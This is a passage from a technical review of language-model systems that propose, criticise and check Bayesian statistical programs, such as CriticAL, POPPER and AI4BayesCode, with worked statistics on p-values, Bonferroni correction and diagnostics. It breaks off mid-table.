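Wahl and colleagues tested the method without a language model, on 20 candidate models that included the true one. The true model grew to about 80% of the population, the highest share possible because each round replaced a fifth of the population at random.

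### Results against simpler loops

For comparison, Wahl and colleagues also ran FunSearch+, an evolutionary search, and a version of the same system with a single particle, which the language model rewrites every time. The table gives the best program's negative log marginal likelihood (lower is better), as the median over ten runs.

| Task | ModelSMC | Single particle | FunSearch+ |
|---|---|---|---|
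| Epidemic (simulated data) | −45,835 | −57,028 | −48,794 |
| Neuron recordings | 256.0 | 243.3 | 254.6 |
| Potassium regulation in the kidney | 42.9 | 36.5 | not run |

The single particle had the best median on all three tasks, with about the same number of new programs, though Wahl and colleagues call the results comparable. In their tests of other population sizes on the neuron task, 5 particles over 150 rounds did better (248) than 150 particles over 5 rounds (267), although the intervals overlap. For finding one good program, it seems better to use a fixed budget to revise the same program many times than to maintain many programs at once.

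The population of models is also supposed to show which mechanisms the data support. In the kidney experiment, Wahl and colleagues replaced the part of a published simulator that describes the hormone aldosterone with a constant, and gave the system 40 measurements. Every run put its weight on a narrow family of feedback mechanisms close to the published one. They conclude that the data were enough to rule out broad classes of alternatives. But an alternative can also be missing because the language model never wrote it. The simulator was published in 2022, so it may well have been in the model's training data.

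### Omissions that every candidate shares

The neuron experiment shows how alike the candidates from one language model can be. The task was to add ion channels to a standard simulator of a nerve cell. Across ten runs, Wahl and colleagues collected 1,445 usable programs, and about 98% of them added the same slow potassium current, alone or with something else. The current may well be right, since it improved the match to the recordings. But the runs were not independent, because they all used the same language model and prompt, so their agreement is weak evidence against mechanisms that almost none of the programs contained.

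Averaging protects against a lucky winner. If several programs explain the data about equally well and disagree about the answer, the average reports the disagreement, which a single chosen program would hide. It can't do this for a possibility that is missing from the sample. Suppose a language model writes the right kind of program once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 1,024 will then miss it about 90% of the time, and the weights will still add up to 1. Domke's analysis puts a figure on the cost. For a quantity whose estimates stay within $\delta$ of the correct average, the sampling variance is at most about

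$$\frac{\delta^2}{N}\Big(1+\chi^2\big(p(m\mid x,t)\,\|\,p(m\mid t)\big)\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the data move the probabilities from the language model's prior. If nearly all the posterior belongs on a program with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, the bracket is about 10,000, so the sample has to be much larger than that. Domke concludes that the language model's prior needs to be broad.

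For the machine with good and bad weeks, the program with a separate rate for each day puts the chance of more than 60 faults in a week at 0.2% instead of the correct 7.5%, and the steady-rate program puts it at practically zero. A weighted average of the two predictions lies between them, so no weights, whether from marginal likelihood or from stacking, can raise it above 0.2%. Adding hundreds of other programs that treat the days as independent would not help much if they all match the daily counts. At least one candidate has to include the tendency of bad days to fall in the same week.

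Drawing more samples helps if the language model occasionally generates that idea. Otherwise, a failed prediction has to prompt the model to generate it, as in Murphy's system. The weights can't do this because they only compare the candidates with one another.

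## Turning a language model's criticism into a statistical test

When every candidate program leaves out the same thing, the loop needs a critic to find it. But a language model critic can also name faults that aren't there. BoxLM prompts its critic to list discrepancies, so the critic may list some even for a correct program.

Studies of AI reviewers in other fields give an idea of how common invented faults are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewers on clean copies of scientific papers and had a panel judge each flag they raised. For the leading systems, only 3% of flags about general issues were false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), language models that reviewed hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. The results in *PRISM* (2026) are more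 reassuring. One paper reviewer invented 3.6% of the flaws it reported and another invented 16.2%, but none of the invented flaws were critical.

A reviewer's severity ratings don't help much in telling real faults from invented ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers labeled 70.0% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but they also gave those labels to 54.7% of the findings counted as false (a few of which may be real). A critic of statistical models makes mostly mathematical claims, so its opinions need some outside check.

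### Automatic criticism before language models

Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, automated the choice of test statistic without a language model. Lloyd had worked on the Automatic Statistician. The new method simulates data from a fitted model and looks for the places where simulated and real points differ most in density. With simulated points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and real points $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it computes the *witness function*

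$$\hat f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m k(x,x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n k(x,y_j)$$

Here $k$ is a kernel that measures how close two points are, such as the squared exponential. The function is positive where the model puts too many points and negative where it puts too few. The maximum mean discrepancy summarises the overall difference in a single number, and resampling shows how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

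Lloyd and Ghahramani tried this on 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light, two of which are extreme outliers. A normal distribution fitted to all 66 failed the test (p < 0.001). The witness function had a trough in the middle and a peak on either side, because the outliers had stretched the fitted curve. When they refitted the curve without the two outliers, the p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the new curve could not explain the outliers at all. With a smooth kernel, the test detects differences that involve many points but can overlook a few extreme ones.

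They also applied the test to held-out data from the 13 time series in the Automatic Statistician's forecasting study. Judging by the p-values they list, and allowing for the number of tests, the test rejected linear regression on 11 series, a single SE kernel on nine, spectral kernels on eight and the Automatic Statistician on four. It did not reject linear regression on the airline series (p = 0.34), although the yearly cycle is obvious in a plot.

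After the test rejected a model, a person still had to do most of the work of finding out what was wrong with it. For the unemployment series, Lloyd and Ghahramani went back to the raw data, saw outliers at the dates where the witness function had peaks and troughs, and worked out that the Gaussian assumption had inflated the variance there. The witness function becomes unreadable with many variables, so they first reduced the data to two dimensions. The test could also require a lot of computation. *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016) describes a rerun on a regression example that took 10,000 simulated samples to give stable p-values.

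### How CriticAL works

Michael Li, who led the work on BoxLM, built CriticAL with Vivek Vajipey, Noah Goodman and Emily Fox. In *CriticAL*, the language model proposes things to measure, and a calculation decides whether each one reveals a misfit:

1. *Propose.* GPT-4 Turbo reads the program's code and a description of the dataset and its columns. It doesn't see the data or the program's predictions. It writes a set of test statistics, each a Python function that takes a table and returns one number.
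2. *Simulate.* Software draws $m$ datasets from the fitted program and applies every function to each of them.
3. *Compare.* The software applies the same functions to the real data and computes a p-value for each statistic.
4. *Correct.* It adjusts the p-values for the number of tests, using the Bonferroni correction.
5. *Explain.* A language model receives the code of a function and its p-value, and describes the discrepancy in prose for whoever will revise the program.

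The p-value of a statistic $T$ is the share of simulated datasets on which it is at least as large as on the real data:

$$p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1\big[T(y^{(i)}_{\text{sim}})\ge T(y)\big]$$

For the revised program of the fault record, which treats the days as independent, a useful function would be the correlation between each day's count and the previous day's:

```
def test_statistic(df):
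    y = df["faults"]
    return y.corr(y.shift(1))
```

In data simulated from that program, the correlation is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the machine has good and bad weeks, the correlation over fifty days would typically be around 0.45. Fitting the program takes most of the computing time, so extra checks of this kind add very little.

### Twenty-four tests and 480 simulations

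In most of the experiments the language model proposed 24 statistics per program. If a program is correct and each of 24 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{24}\approx71\%$. The Bonferroni correction therefore requires each test to reach

$$p\le\frac{0.05}{24}=\frac1{480}\approx0.0021$$

This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests overlap, provided that each p-value is itself valid.

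A threshold this low requires several hundred simulated datasets. With only 100, every p-value is a multiple of 0.01, so a p-value falls below the threshold only if no simulated value reaches the real one. For a correct program, that happens in about one test in 101, and 24 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 21% of the time. A common remedy is to count the real dataset as one more simulation. If $k$ of the $m$ simulated values reach the real one, the p-value becomes $(k+1)/(m+1)$, which is never zero and can be as low as 1/480 only with at least 479 simulations. CriticAL's formula omits this correction, and some of its published critiques include a p-value of 0.0.

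Stricter thresholds also miss more real faults. A p-value of 1/480 corresponds to about 2.9 standard deviations, or a day-to-day correlation of roughly 0.4 in the fault record. A typical fifty-day record from a machine with good and bad weeks has a correlation only slightly above that, so the check could easily miss the pattern. Each further proposal makes the threshold stricter for all the others, even if it duplicates one of them. Two of the seven generated functions that the *CriticAL* paper prints as a random sample compute the same quantity, the average range of values within a county.

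### Misfits in the other direction

The p-value is one-sided because the formula counts only simulated values at or above the real one. It is small when the real value is unusually large and close to 1 when the real value is unusually small. Suppose the machine had exactly four faults on each of the fifty days. The real ratio of variance to mean would be 0, while the steady-rate program predicts about 1. The program fits these data very badly, but every simulated ratio is above 0, so $p=1$ and CriticAL would report nothing.

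Whether CriticAL finds a fault can therefore depend on how the language model writes a function. One published example subtracts the spread of radon readings on the first floor from the spread in basements. The p-value is small if the program underestimates that difference and large if it overestimates it. The proposer isn't given the data, so it can't use them to choose the right direction. A two-sided test avoids the problem by doubling the smaller tail probability. With 24 statistics, one tail probability then has to fall to 1/960 for a significant result, which takes about twice as many simulations as a one-sided test.

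The proposer doesn't see the data because a critic that looked first could pick out a feature that arose by chance and then test for it, which would make the p-value meaningless. But the restriction also hides obvious problems. On a dataset about mesquite bushes, where the outcome can't be negative, one program made negative predictions. CriticAL gave no good advice on transforming the data, though other programs in the same public collection take logarithms. Withholding the data also gives weaker protection against testing for chance features in well-known datasets, since GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have described their quirks.

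### A radon dataset with two irrelevant columns

Li, Vajipey and colleagues first compared CriticAL with an ordinary language-model critic on invented data about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Radon levels depended on the floor of the house, the amount of uranium, and random noise. The data also included county and soil, which sound relevant but had no effect. The starting program used uranium but left out the floor. The ordinary critic received the program, the data, and the mean and variance of the program's predictions, much as in BoxLM.

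Each critic produced 20 critiques. Five of CriticAL's were significant at the 1% level, and four of these pointed out that radon differs between floors. The fifth correctly observed that the program failed to reproduce the range of radon values, but didn't link this to the missing floor variable. The ordinary critic recommended generic extensions to the program.

A language model then revised the program after each critique. It often added every available column when it followed the ordinary critic's advice. Most of CriticAL's significant critiques led it to add only the floor column, but the one about the range led it to add columns indiscriminately, because a true statement about the range doesn't indicate what to change.

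This result comes from one invented dataset with one missing column, and CriticAL had a filter that removed 15 of its 20 critiques, while the ordinary critic had no filter. But the filter is the point of the method. The counties in this dataset don't differ, so a statistic comparing them would normally have been insignificant, whereas an opinion that counties matter sounds plausible whatever the data are.

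### Error rates on known misfits

The next experiment measured how often CriticAL is right. Li, Vajipey and colleagues generated data from three kinds of statistical model and paired each dataset with either the correct model or one that lacked an important feature. The faulty models were a Gaussian for data with heavy tails, a Poisson for counts that vary more than a Poisson allows, and a logistic growth curve. Each pairing had 20 new datasets. CriticAL proposed 24 statistics each time and declared a misfit if the smallest corrected p-value was below the threshold.

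The false positive rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false positive rate, CriticAL also found more of the real misfits than a fixed check of the mean and variance. It used statistics suited to each case, such as kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) for the Gaussian and the ratio of variance to mean for the Poisson.

The fixed check was easy to beat, because a fitted Gaussian will usually match the mean and variance of the data whatever their tails look like. A stronger comparison would have used more fixed statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros used in *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026). The misfits were also textbook cases, and *CriticAL* uses the variance-to-mean ratio of a Poisson model to explain what a test statistic is. So the experiment shows that the language model can recall the standard diagnostic for a standard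 mistake, which is useful but easier than working out what an unfamiliar program fails to capture.

For the growth curve, one generated statistic counts the intervals in which the population rose. A similar statistic, such as the change over the early years, might have revealed the poor fit of the logistic curve that BoxLM fitted to the falcon data. But the real falcon population declined at first, so its early change would be lower than in the simulated data, and the one-sided formula would not detect the difference unless the function reversed the sign.

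### What the judges compared

Li, Vajipey and colleagues then ran CriticAL on 36 expert-written programs with real data from a public collection. Three doctoral students with expertise in statistics compared its critiques of ten of these programs with an ordinary critic's, without knowing which method had produced which. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged critiques on a larger scale.

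| Criterion | Language-model judges preferred CriticAL | Agreement with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent: a reader can follow how the critic reached its conclusion | About 97% | 100% for both judges |
| Tailored to this program and dataset | About 98% | 100% for both judges |
| Actionable: it helps someone revise the program | About 76% | 80% (GPT-4o), 90% (Claude) |

CriticAL's critiques come with runnable code, which almost guarantees a win on transparency and probably made them easy to recognise. One student liked being able to check the code immediately. The three criteria don't include correctness, so a clear and specific critique could have scored well even if the fault it described didn't exist.

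Many of the statistics compare parts of the data. For example, a program with one noise level for all houses can match the overall spread of radon readings while overestimating the spread on one floor and underestimating it on the other. A statistic computed separately for each floor reveals this, so the reader can see which assumption to change.

### Revising the experts' programs

In the last experiment, a language model revised the experts' programs using the code of a significant statistic and a prose critique. For each program, it worked on up to five statistics and made three attempts at each. The software fitted the revised programs and kept the one with the best leave-one-out score. Li, Vajipey and colleagues set the significance level at 0.15 after looking at the corrected p-values. They argued that a weak discrepancy can still lead to a better program, which is reasonable if the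 final choice depends on the score.

The best revision beat the expert's program by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases and lost by that margin in 6%. CriticAL's revision beat that of a critic that read only the program's code by more than two standard errors in 53% of cases and lost by that margin in 29%.

These percentages correspond to 14, 1, 9 and 5 cases out of 17. The paper counts 18 significant discrepancies, so about half of the 36 programs seem to have dropped out because CriticAL found nothing to revise. Seventeen cases are weak evidence of an advantage over the code-only critic. If the two critics were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time. The cases also aren't fully independent, since 27 of the original 36 programs analyse radon, children's test scores, earnings or mesquite bushes.

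Keeping the best of up to 15 attempts also raises the 82% figure. Some of those attempts might have improved the program without any critique, and a run of 15 revisions without critiques would show how many. The code-only critic's five wins suggest that a language model can often guess what is wrong with a published program just by reading it.

### What a significant result leaves open

A small corrected p-value is good evidence, which an opinion in prose can't offer, that the fitted program rarely generates data like the real data in one respect. It doesn't show that the program's assumptions are at fault. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), inaccurate fitting can also make a predictive check fail.

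The p-value doesn't measure how large the misfit is, because with enough data even a trivial misfit becomes statistically significant. CriticAL's explaining step receives the code and the p-value but not the real or simulated values of the statistic, so the language model that writes the critique can't tell a trivial misfit from a serious one.

The test does not check the critique's explanation. In one published critique, the statistic measures how radon readings vary between floors, but the text attributes the discrepancy to the assumption that floor has the same effect in every county. That may be right, but the test doesn't compare counties. In the fault record, a high correlation between successive days could come from good and bad weeks, from gradual wear that ends with a repair, or from a fault that persists until someone notices it. All three would make the same check fail, but the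 chance of more than 60 faults in a week could differ between them.

A revised program can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Lloyd and Ghahramani simulated data from five clusters, one of which had heavy tails, and fitted five Gaussians. The test gave p = 0.05, and the witness function picked out the badly fitted cluster. The natural remedy was a more flexible kind of cluster, but fitting ten Gaussians also made the discrepancy undetectable.

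If no statistic is significant, that result applies only to the features measured by the language model's statistics, each tested in one direction and at a strict threshold. CriticAL also tests a program on the same data used to fit it. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), the version of the check that is calibrated under standard conditions uses held-out data.

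### Later systems

Li and Goodman also worked on auto-psych, the system that models which coin-flip sequences people find more random. Prystawski and colleagues adapted CriticAL as its critic, using a two-sided p-value. The critic also receives each statistic's value on the real data and the mean and standard deviation of its simulated values, and it has to state the direction of the misfit. But they dropped the correction for multiple tests. With eight independent statistics at the 5% level, a correct program would get at least one false criticism about 34% of the time. Their critic also reads a sample of the responses before it proposes anything, and the only safeguard against fishing for low p-values is an instruction not to do it.

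False alarms do less harm in auto-psych than in a one-off report, because the software scores every revision and each new experiment adds new data. A wrong explanation is harder to rule out, because programs that describe different mental processes can make similar predictions, as the final programs did in three independent runs with human participants. Two runs ended with programs in which people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness, and the third ended with a version of a Bayesian theory.

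A different way to handle repeated testing comes from Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, another project that included Li. Their system, POPPER, starts from a hypothesis in words, such as that a certain gene regulates a certain protein. Language-model agents derive consequences and test them one at a time. POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect:

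$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. The agents can stop at any point or add another test without raising the false positive rate above 5%. With $\kappa=\tfrac12$, which matches a published example, a p-value of 1 halves the product and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself, which is stricter than Bonferroni with 24 tests. But two tests with p-values of 0.01 are enough together, though neither would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

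POPPER tests claims about the world and has no step for criticising a fitted program. Using its e-values in Box's loop would also require new data. Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the agents choose each test without seeing the data it will use, and that their training was independent of those data. In a loop with one fixed dataset, the critic's later proposals would break the first assumption because they respond to results from the same data.

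## Bayesian diagnostics as a check on programs written by language models

CriticAL has a language model invent test statistics for each program. A simpler approach is to run the same standard diagnostics on every program. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Jian Xu and three colleagues (2026) measured how many faults these diagnostics catch and whether their results help a language model repair the program.

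### Code that runs with the wrong statistics

Developers usually check software with unit tests, which run code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. For a probabilistic program, nobody knows the right posterior in advance, so Xu and colleagues define a unit test as a check that the program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape. The steady-rate program for the fault record passes this test. Its only mistake is the word `Poisson`, which would be correct for a machine with a constant fault rate.

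Xu and colleagues call a fault like this "code-invisible" because a competent programmer who hasn't seen the data can't find it by reading the program. Their other examples include Gaussian noise for data with outliers and a plain Poisson model for counts with too many zeros. Visible faults include a noise level fixed at 0.05 for no reason. Nearly all the language models repaired the visible faults whatever feedback they received, so the repair results below concern the invisible ones.

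### The four diagnostics

*Posterior predictive checks* work as in CriticAL, but with fixed statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros. (For some kinds of data, the list of planted faults also mentions skewness and autocorrelation.) If $u$ is CriticAL's one-sided p-value for a statistic, the check uses

$$p_T=\min(u,\,1-u)$$

This is small for misfits in either direction.

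The *held-out log score* of a misspecified program should fall below a correct program's once there are enough held-out data.

*Sampler diagnostics*, like those that AutoStan's agent receives, show whether the inference software explored the posterior properly. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain of draws and $V$ is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains R-hat is given by

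$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+V/W}$$

The usual version splits each chain in half first. With two chains, a value of 1.05 then means the chains settled about half a posterior standard deviation apart.

Divergences often come from a funnel-shaped posterior. In a hierarchical program, each group has its own mean $\theta_j$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the group means must lie very close to $\mu$, so the posterior narrows sharply. A step size that suits the wide part is far too large for the narrow part, and the numerical method fails there. One such program had an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergences. The standard remedy is to write $\theta_j=\mu+\tau z_j$, with each $z_j$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. This describes the same statistical model in a form the sampler can handle. The fault in the original form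 is therefore computational, although Xu and colleagues count it as a misspecification.

*Simulation-based calibration* tests the inference software on data for which the answer is known:

1. Draw a parameter value $\theta_0$ from the program's prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the program with that value.
3. Fit the program to the simulated data and take $S$ posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below $\theta_0$.

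Given the simulated data, $\theta_0$ and the posterior draws all come from the same distribution, so the count should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to $S$. If the software reported normal posteriors half as wide as they should be, $\theta_0$ would lie outside the middle 90% of the draws about 41% of the time instead of 10%, and over many repetitions the counts would cluster near 0 and $S$.

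The real data play no part in this procedure. The steady-rate program therefore passes, however badly it describes the machine.

### The pass rule

Xu and colleagues combine the diagnostics into one rule. A program passes if

- it runs;
- R-hat is below 1.05;
- there are at most 15 divergences;
- $p_T$ is at least 0.01 for every test statistic;
- its held-out log score is no more than 0.15 below the score of a correct reference program.

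The rule leaves out simulation-based calibration and the effective sample size. In the detection experiments, the rule allows 15 divergences in 1,200 draws, while *RefineStat*'s check allows none. But *RefineStat* accepts a program that passes any five of its seven checks, so it can accept one with many divergences. All seven checks concern the sampler or the reliability of the leave-one-out score, and none compares simulated data with real data. The steady-rate program could pass all seven, in which case only the ranking by score could expose it.

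With a tolerance of 0.15, a program can pass while giving a typical held-out observation 14% less density than the correct program does. On the fault record, the steady-rate program would score about 0.4 per day below the negative binomial on average, so it would clearly fail. Smaller mistakes can pass, though. In Dürr's main AutoStan run, all the improvements after the first change added up to only 0.09, which is less than the tolerance.

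### Two hundred planted faults

The benchmark has 20 pairs of programs and covers 14 kinds of fault. Each pair contains a correct program and one that runs but has a planted fault. Each pair has ten random datasets, which gives 200 cases.

| Checks used | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
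| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score alone, against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a standard regression's held-out score | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus the best score from a small library of models | 78% | 2% |
| The full rule, with the correct program's score | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged faulty programs no more often than correct ones, and adding it to the predictive checks and sampler diagnostics left the detection rate at 62%. *Calibration, Not Compilation* suggests that uneven rank counts can reveal a misspecified model. However, a program can misrepresent the real data and still pass, because the method tests it on data simulated from the program itself.

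Predictive checks and held-out scores each caught nearly 60% of the faults, and the full rule caught 88%, so the two methods mostly catch different faults. For example, if a regression leaves out a variable that matters, its noise term grows to absorb the missing effect. The overall spread of the simulated data then looks right, but individual predictions are less accurate, which lowers the held-out score.

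The 88% figure depends on having a correct program to compare with, and an analyst who had one wouldn't need to check another. Xu and colleagues call it an upper bound and give 62–78% as the range for practical use. Even 78% may be optimistic for unusual problems, because the benchmark consists of classical statistical models with few parameters, and a small library of standard models probably contains something close to the right answer for many of them.

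The test conditions also favoured a low false alarm rate. The correct program sets the reference score, so it can hardly fail the comparison. Xu and colleagues also left out mixtures and Bayesian neural networks, because the sampler failed on the correct programs too. They acknowledge that the 2% rate is therefore a lower bound. In a separate analysis that varied the strictness of the rule, it caught 76% of the faults at a 1% false alarm rate and 91% at 5%.

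The diagnostics also give some indication of what is wrong. A simple rule, such as guessing "too many zeros" when the count of zeros is out of line, identified the right kind of fault in 61% of the detected cases and included it in the top two guesses in 77%. Most of the errors involved three faults that each make the simulated data vary too little.

### Repairing the invisible faults

For the repair experiment, Xu and colleagues chose four invisible faults and gave the faulty programs to fifteen language models. Each language model could revise a program up to three times, and the loop stopped if the program passed the rule. The feedback took one of three forms:

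- a statement that the model might be misspecified and a request to correct it ("no feedback");
- the result of the unit tests, which was always a pass if the program ran;
- the diagnostics, with a plain description of the misfit but no suggested remedy.

Across 228 matched attempts, repairs succeeded in 46% of cases with the diagnostics, 36% with no feedback and 27% with unit tests. The diagnostics succeeded where no feedback failed in 42 pairs, and the reverse happened in 19 ($p=0.004$). The p-value assumes the pairs are independent, although they all involve the same four faults.

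Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired nine of its twelve programs when told only that something might be wrong, but three when told that all the unit tests had passed, so reporting the passing tests was worse than giving no information. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of twelve for six of the language models.

| Language model | No feedback | Unit tests | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
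| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The weakest language models could not turn a correct diagnosis into a better program. Describing the misfit in words instead of raw numbers raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 33% to 50%, but left the 7-billion-parameter version at 0%. Language models of intermediate ability gained the most; they could apply the right remedy but did not do so unprompted.

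The newest OpenAI model tested, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, did no better with the diagnostics than without them. All fifteen language models tested are older than Claude Opus 5.5, which Yuh and colleagues used. The repair results may therefore be a poor guide to current models, which might fix these four faults without help. The diagnostics might still help with harder faults.

### Programs written from scratch

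Planted faults might not resemble the mistakes that language models make. Xu and colleagues therefore gave nine language models short, neutral descriptions of nine kinds of task and asked each model for 45 programs. They compared the programs' held-out scores with that of a correct program for each task.

Between 74% and 100% of the programs ran. Of those, the share that was misspecified ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24% and GPT-5.1 at 34%. GPT-5.5 was not included. The common mistakes were similar to the planted ones, including the wrong noise distribution and too little allowance for variation.

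These rates allow a rough estimate of how many programs that pass the checks are still misspecified. If 15% of all programs are misspecified, and the checks catch 78% of those and wrongly reject 2% of the rest, then about 4% of the programs that pass are misspecified. If 47% of all programs are misspecified, about 17% of those that pass are. Without a library of models to compare with, the 4% and 17% rise to about 6% and 26%. These estimates assume that the checks catch natural mistakes as often as planted ones.

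Xu and colleagues then compared six kinds of feedback on 98 misspecified programs from seven of the language models. The diagnostics led to a repair in 84% of cases. Review by another language model, which saw the program and a summary of the data, led to a repair in 71% ($p=0.029$). The repair rate was 63% with a general checklist for Bayesian modelling, 46% with either a data summary or no feedback, and 36% with unit tests.

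The results are less clear for individual language models. Diagnostics did better than the reviewer for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-flash and the weak GPT-4o-mini, and tied with it for the other five. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired every program without feedback, but 71% with diagnostics. The pooled figures also don't match the rest of the paper. Its rates imply that all nine language models together wrote about 93 misspecified programs that ran, fewer than the 98 it attributes to seven of them. The advantage of diagnostics over no feedback appears for most of the stronger language models, but the 13-point lead over a reviewer is less well supported.

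### Faults that pass

Of the planted faults, the full rule missed wrong link functions most often, catching them only 26% of the time. In one version of this fault, the program models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome as a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Such a program can reproduce the overall share of yes answers and still give the wrong probabilities at particular inputs. The fixed list of statistics doesn't reveal these errors, but a statistic designed for the program, like those CriticAL generates, might.

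Predictions can also be too wide in a way that hides the fault. The full rule missed 20% of the programs that ignored differences between groups. Suppose the groups' means have a variance of 2 and the noise within each group has a variance of 9. A program that ignores the groups will estimate a noise variance of about 11, and its simulated data will have the right overall spread. With plenty of data, its held-out score is lower than the correct program's by

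$$\tfrac12\log\frac{11}{9}\approx0.10$$

so it also passes the last condition of the rule. In this setting, the pooled program passes whenever group differences account for less than about a quarter of the total variance. Comparing the groups' means would expose it immediately.

Other faults leave the predictions almost unchanged. *RefineStat* describes small language models that give PyMC a variance where it expects a standard deviation, as in `sigma=sigma**2`. If `sigma` is unknown, fitting can compensate. When the noise has a standard deviation of 9, `sigma` is then estimated as 3, and an analyst who reads that as the noise level will underestimate it by a factor of three. Two programs can also make the same predictions from different causal structures. For example, high temperatures might cause a machine's faults, or a failing part might cause both the heat and the faults. Xu and colleagues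 accept that no predictive check can separate such programs.

The opposite error is to blame the model for a failure of inference. A rule that rejects every program with a high R-hat would have discarded the outlier mixture in Dürr's AutoStan run, where fixing one parameter made the chains agree.

### When the language model also writes the sampler

The systems described so far leave inference to established software such as PyMC or Stan, which doesn't suit some models well. Stan, for example, has limited support for unknown quantities that take discrete values. For these cases, *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses a language model to turn a description in ordinary English into a working sampler. Because the language model writes the inference code, that code becomes another possible source of error.

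The system limits this risk by supplying tested components. The language model divides the unknown quantities into blocks, assigns a ready-made sampling algorithm to each one and writes the code that connects them. Before it writes anything, the user has to confirm the formulas. Afterwards, the sampler goes through three stages of checks:

- *Compilation.* The code has to compile.
- *Code checks.* The language model works through 26 items. Some look for errors that would silently change the posterior, such as a parameter that the sampler never updates. Another compares gradients that the language model derived with gradients that software calculated automatically.
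- *A trial run.* The sampler fits data simulated from the stated model. R-hat has to be below 1.05, and at most one of the main summary statistics may fall outside its predictive interval.

If a check fails, the language model revises the code, usually up to five times. The last stage has the same limitation as simulation-based calibration because its trial data come from the stated model. It can show that a sampler is faulty, but a correct Poisson sampler would pass even if the analyst's real counts don't follow a Poisson distribution. It is also a weaker test than simulation-based calibration because it uses one simulated dataset instead of checking posterior ranks over many.

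To test the finished samplers more thoroughly, Zou and colleagues compared them with established software on 100 simulated datasets for each model. They calculated R-hat with one chain from each program, so that a high value would mean the two gave different posteriors. Claude Opus 4.7 produced samplers that passed validation for all 136 models in the benchmark. Three of these models had no established version. Of the other 133, only one, a model for learning the structure of a network, had a typical R-hat above 1.01, though still below 1.05.

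Two samplers can agree on a wrong answer. For one regression on mesquite bushes, the 95% intervals from both programs contained the true values only 56% of the time. The simulated data probably didn't match the model, even though each benchmark model was supposed to be correct for its data.

Zou and colleagues also generated 80 samplers for 16 models with the code checks and trial run switched off, then applied them afterwards. Only 43 passed the code checks, and 28 of those passed the trial run. The samplers that passed both agreed closely with established versions where these existed. Some of the other 52 may have been correct, because some code checks concern efficiency or documentation, such as whether a comment explains the choice of algorithm. Zou and colleagues don't report comparing the rejected samplers with established software, so we can't tell how many of the rejections were justified.

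Newer language models need the system less. When Opus 4.7 wrote samplers from a plain request, without the components or the checks, two did not run and 23 had an R-hat of at least 1.01 against the established software. With Opus 5, that number fell to seven, and only three of those were above 1.05. A faulty sampler can appear to work well. Opus 4.7's sampler for a hierarchical model of dogs learning to avoid shocks ran in a hundredth of a second and produced the equivalent of about 1,500 independent draws. But its 95% intervals contained the true values 36% of the time, compared with 94% for the established software, and its R-hat against that software was 1.66.

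Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can survive all of their checks. They recommend the system for exploration, and suggest confirming results by fitting the same model in an established system where possible. They also found no reliable way to tell a coding error from a model whose parameters the data cannot determine, since both can produce the same poor diagnostics.

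## How well AI agents analyse data

Xu and colleagues could measure how well their diagnostics worked because they had planted the faults themselves. An AI agent that answers a research question from raw data also has to decide what to measure, which rows to drop and which variables to include, and usually nobody knows the right choices in advance. Researchers have graded such agents by comparing their answers with known findings and their decisions with those of experts, and by running their code. Others have given many agents the same data to see how much their conclusions differ.

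### A right answer from a wrong model

Suppose someone asks for the average number of faults per day in the fault record. Three different programs could produce an answer. The figures below are rough calculations from the earlier values (a mean of 4 and, where the rate varies, a variance of 12).

| Program | Average per day | Standard error of the average | Chance of more than 60 faults in a week |
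|---|---|---|---|
| One steady rate | 4 | 0.3 | Practically 0 |
| A new rate each day | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
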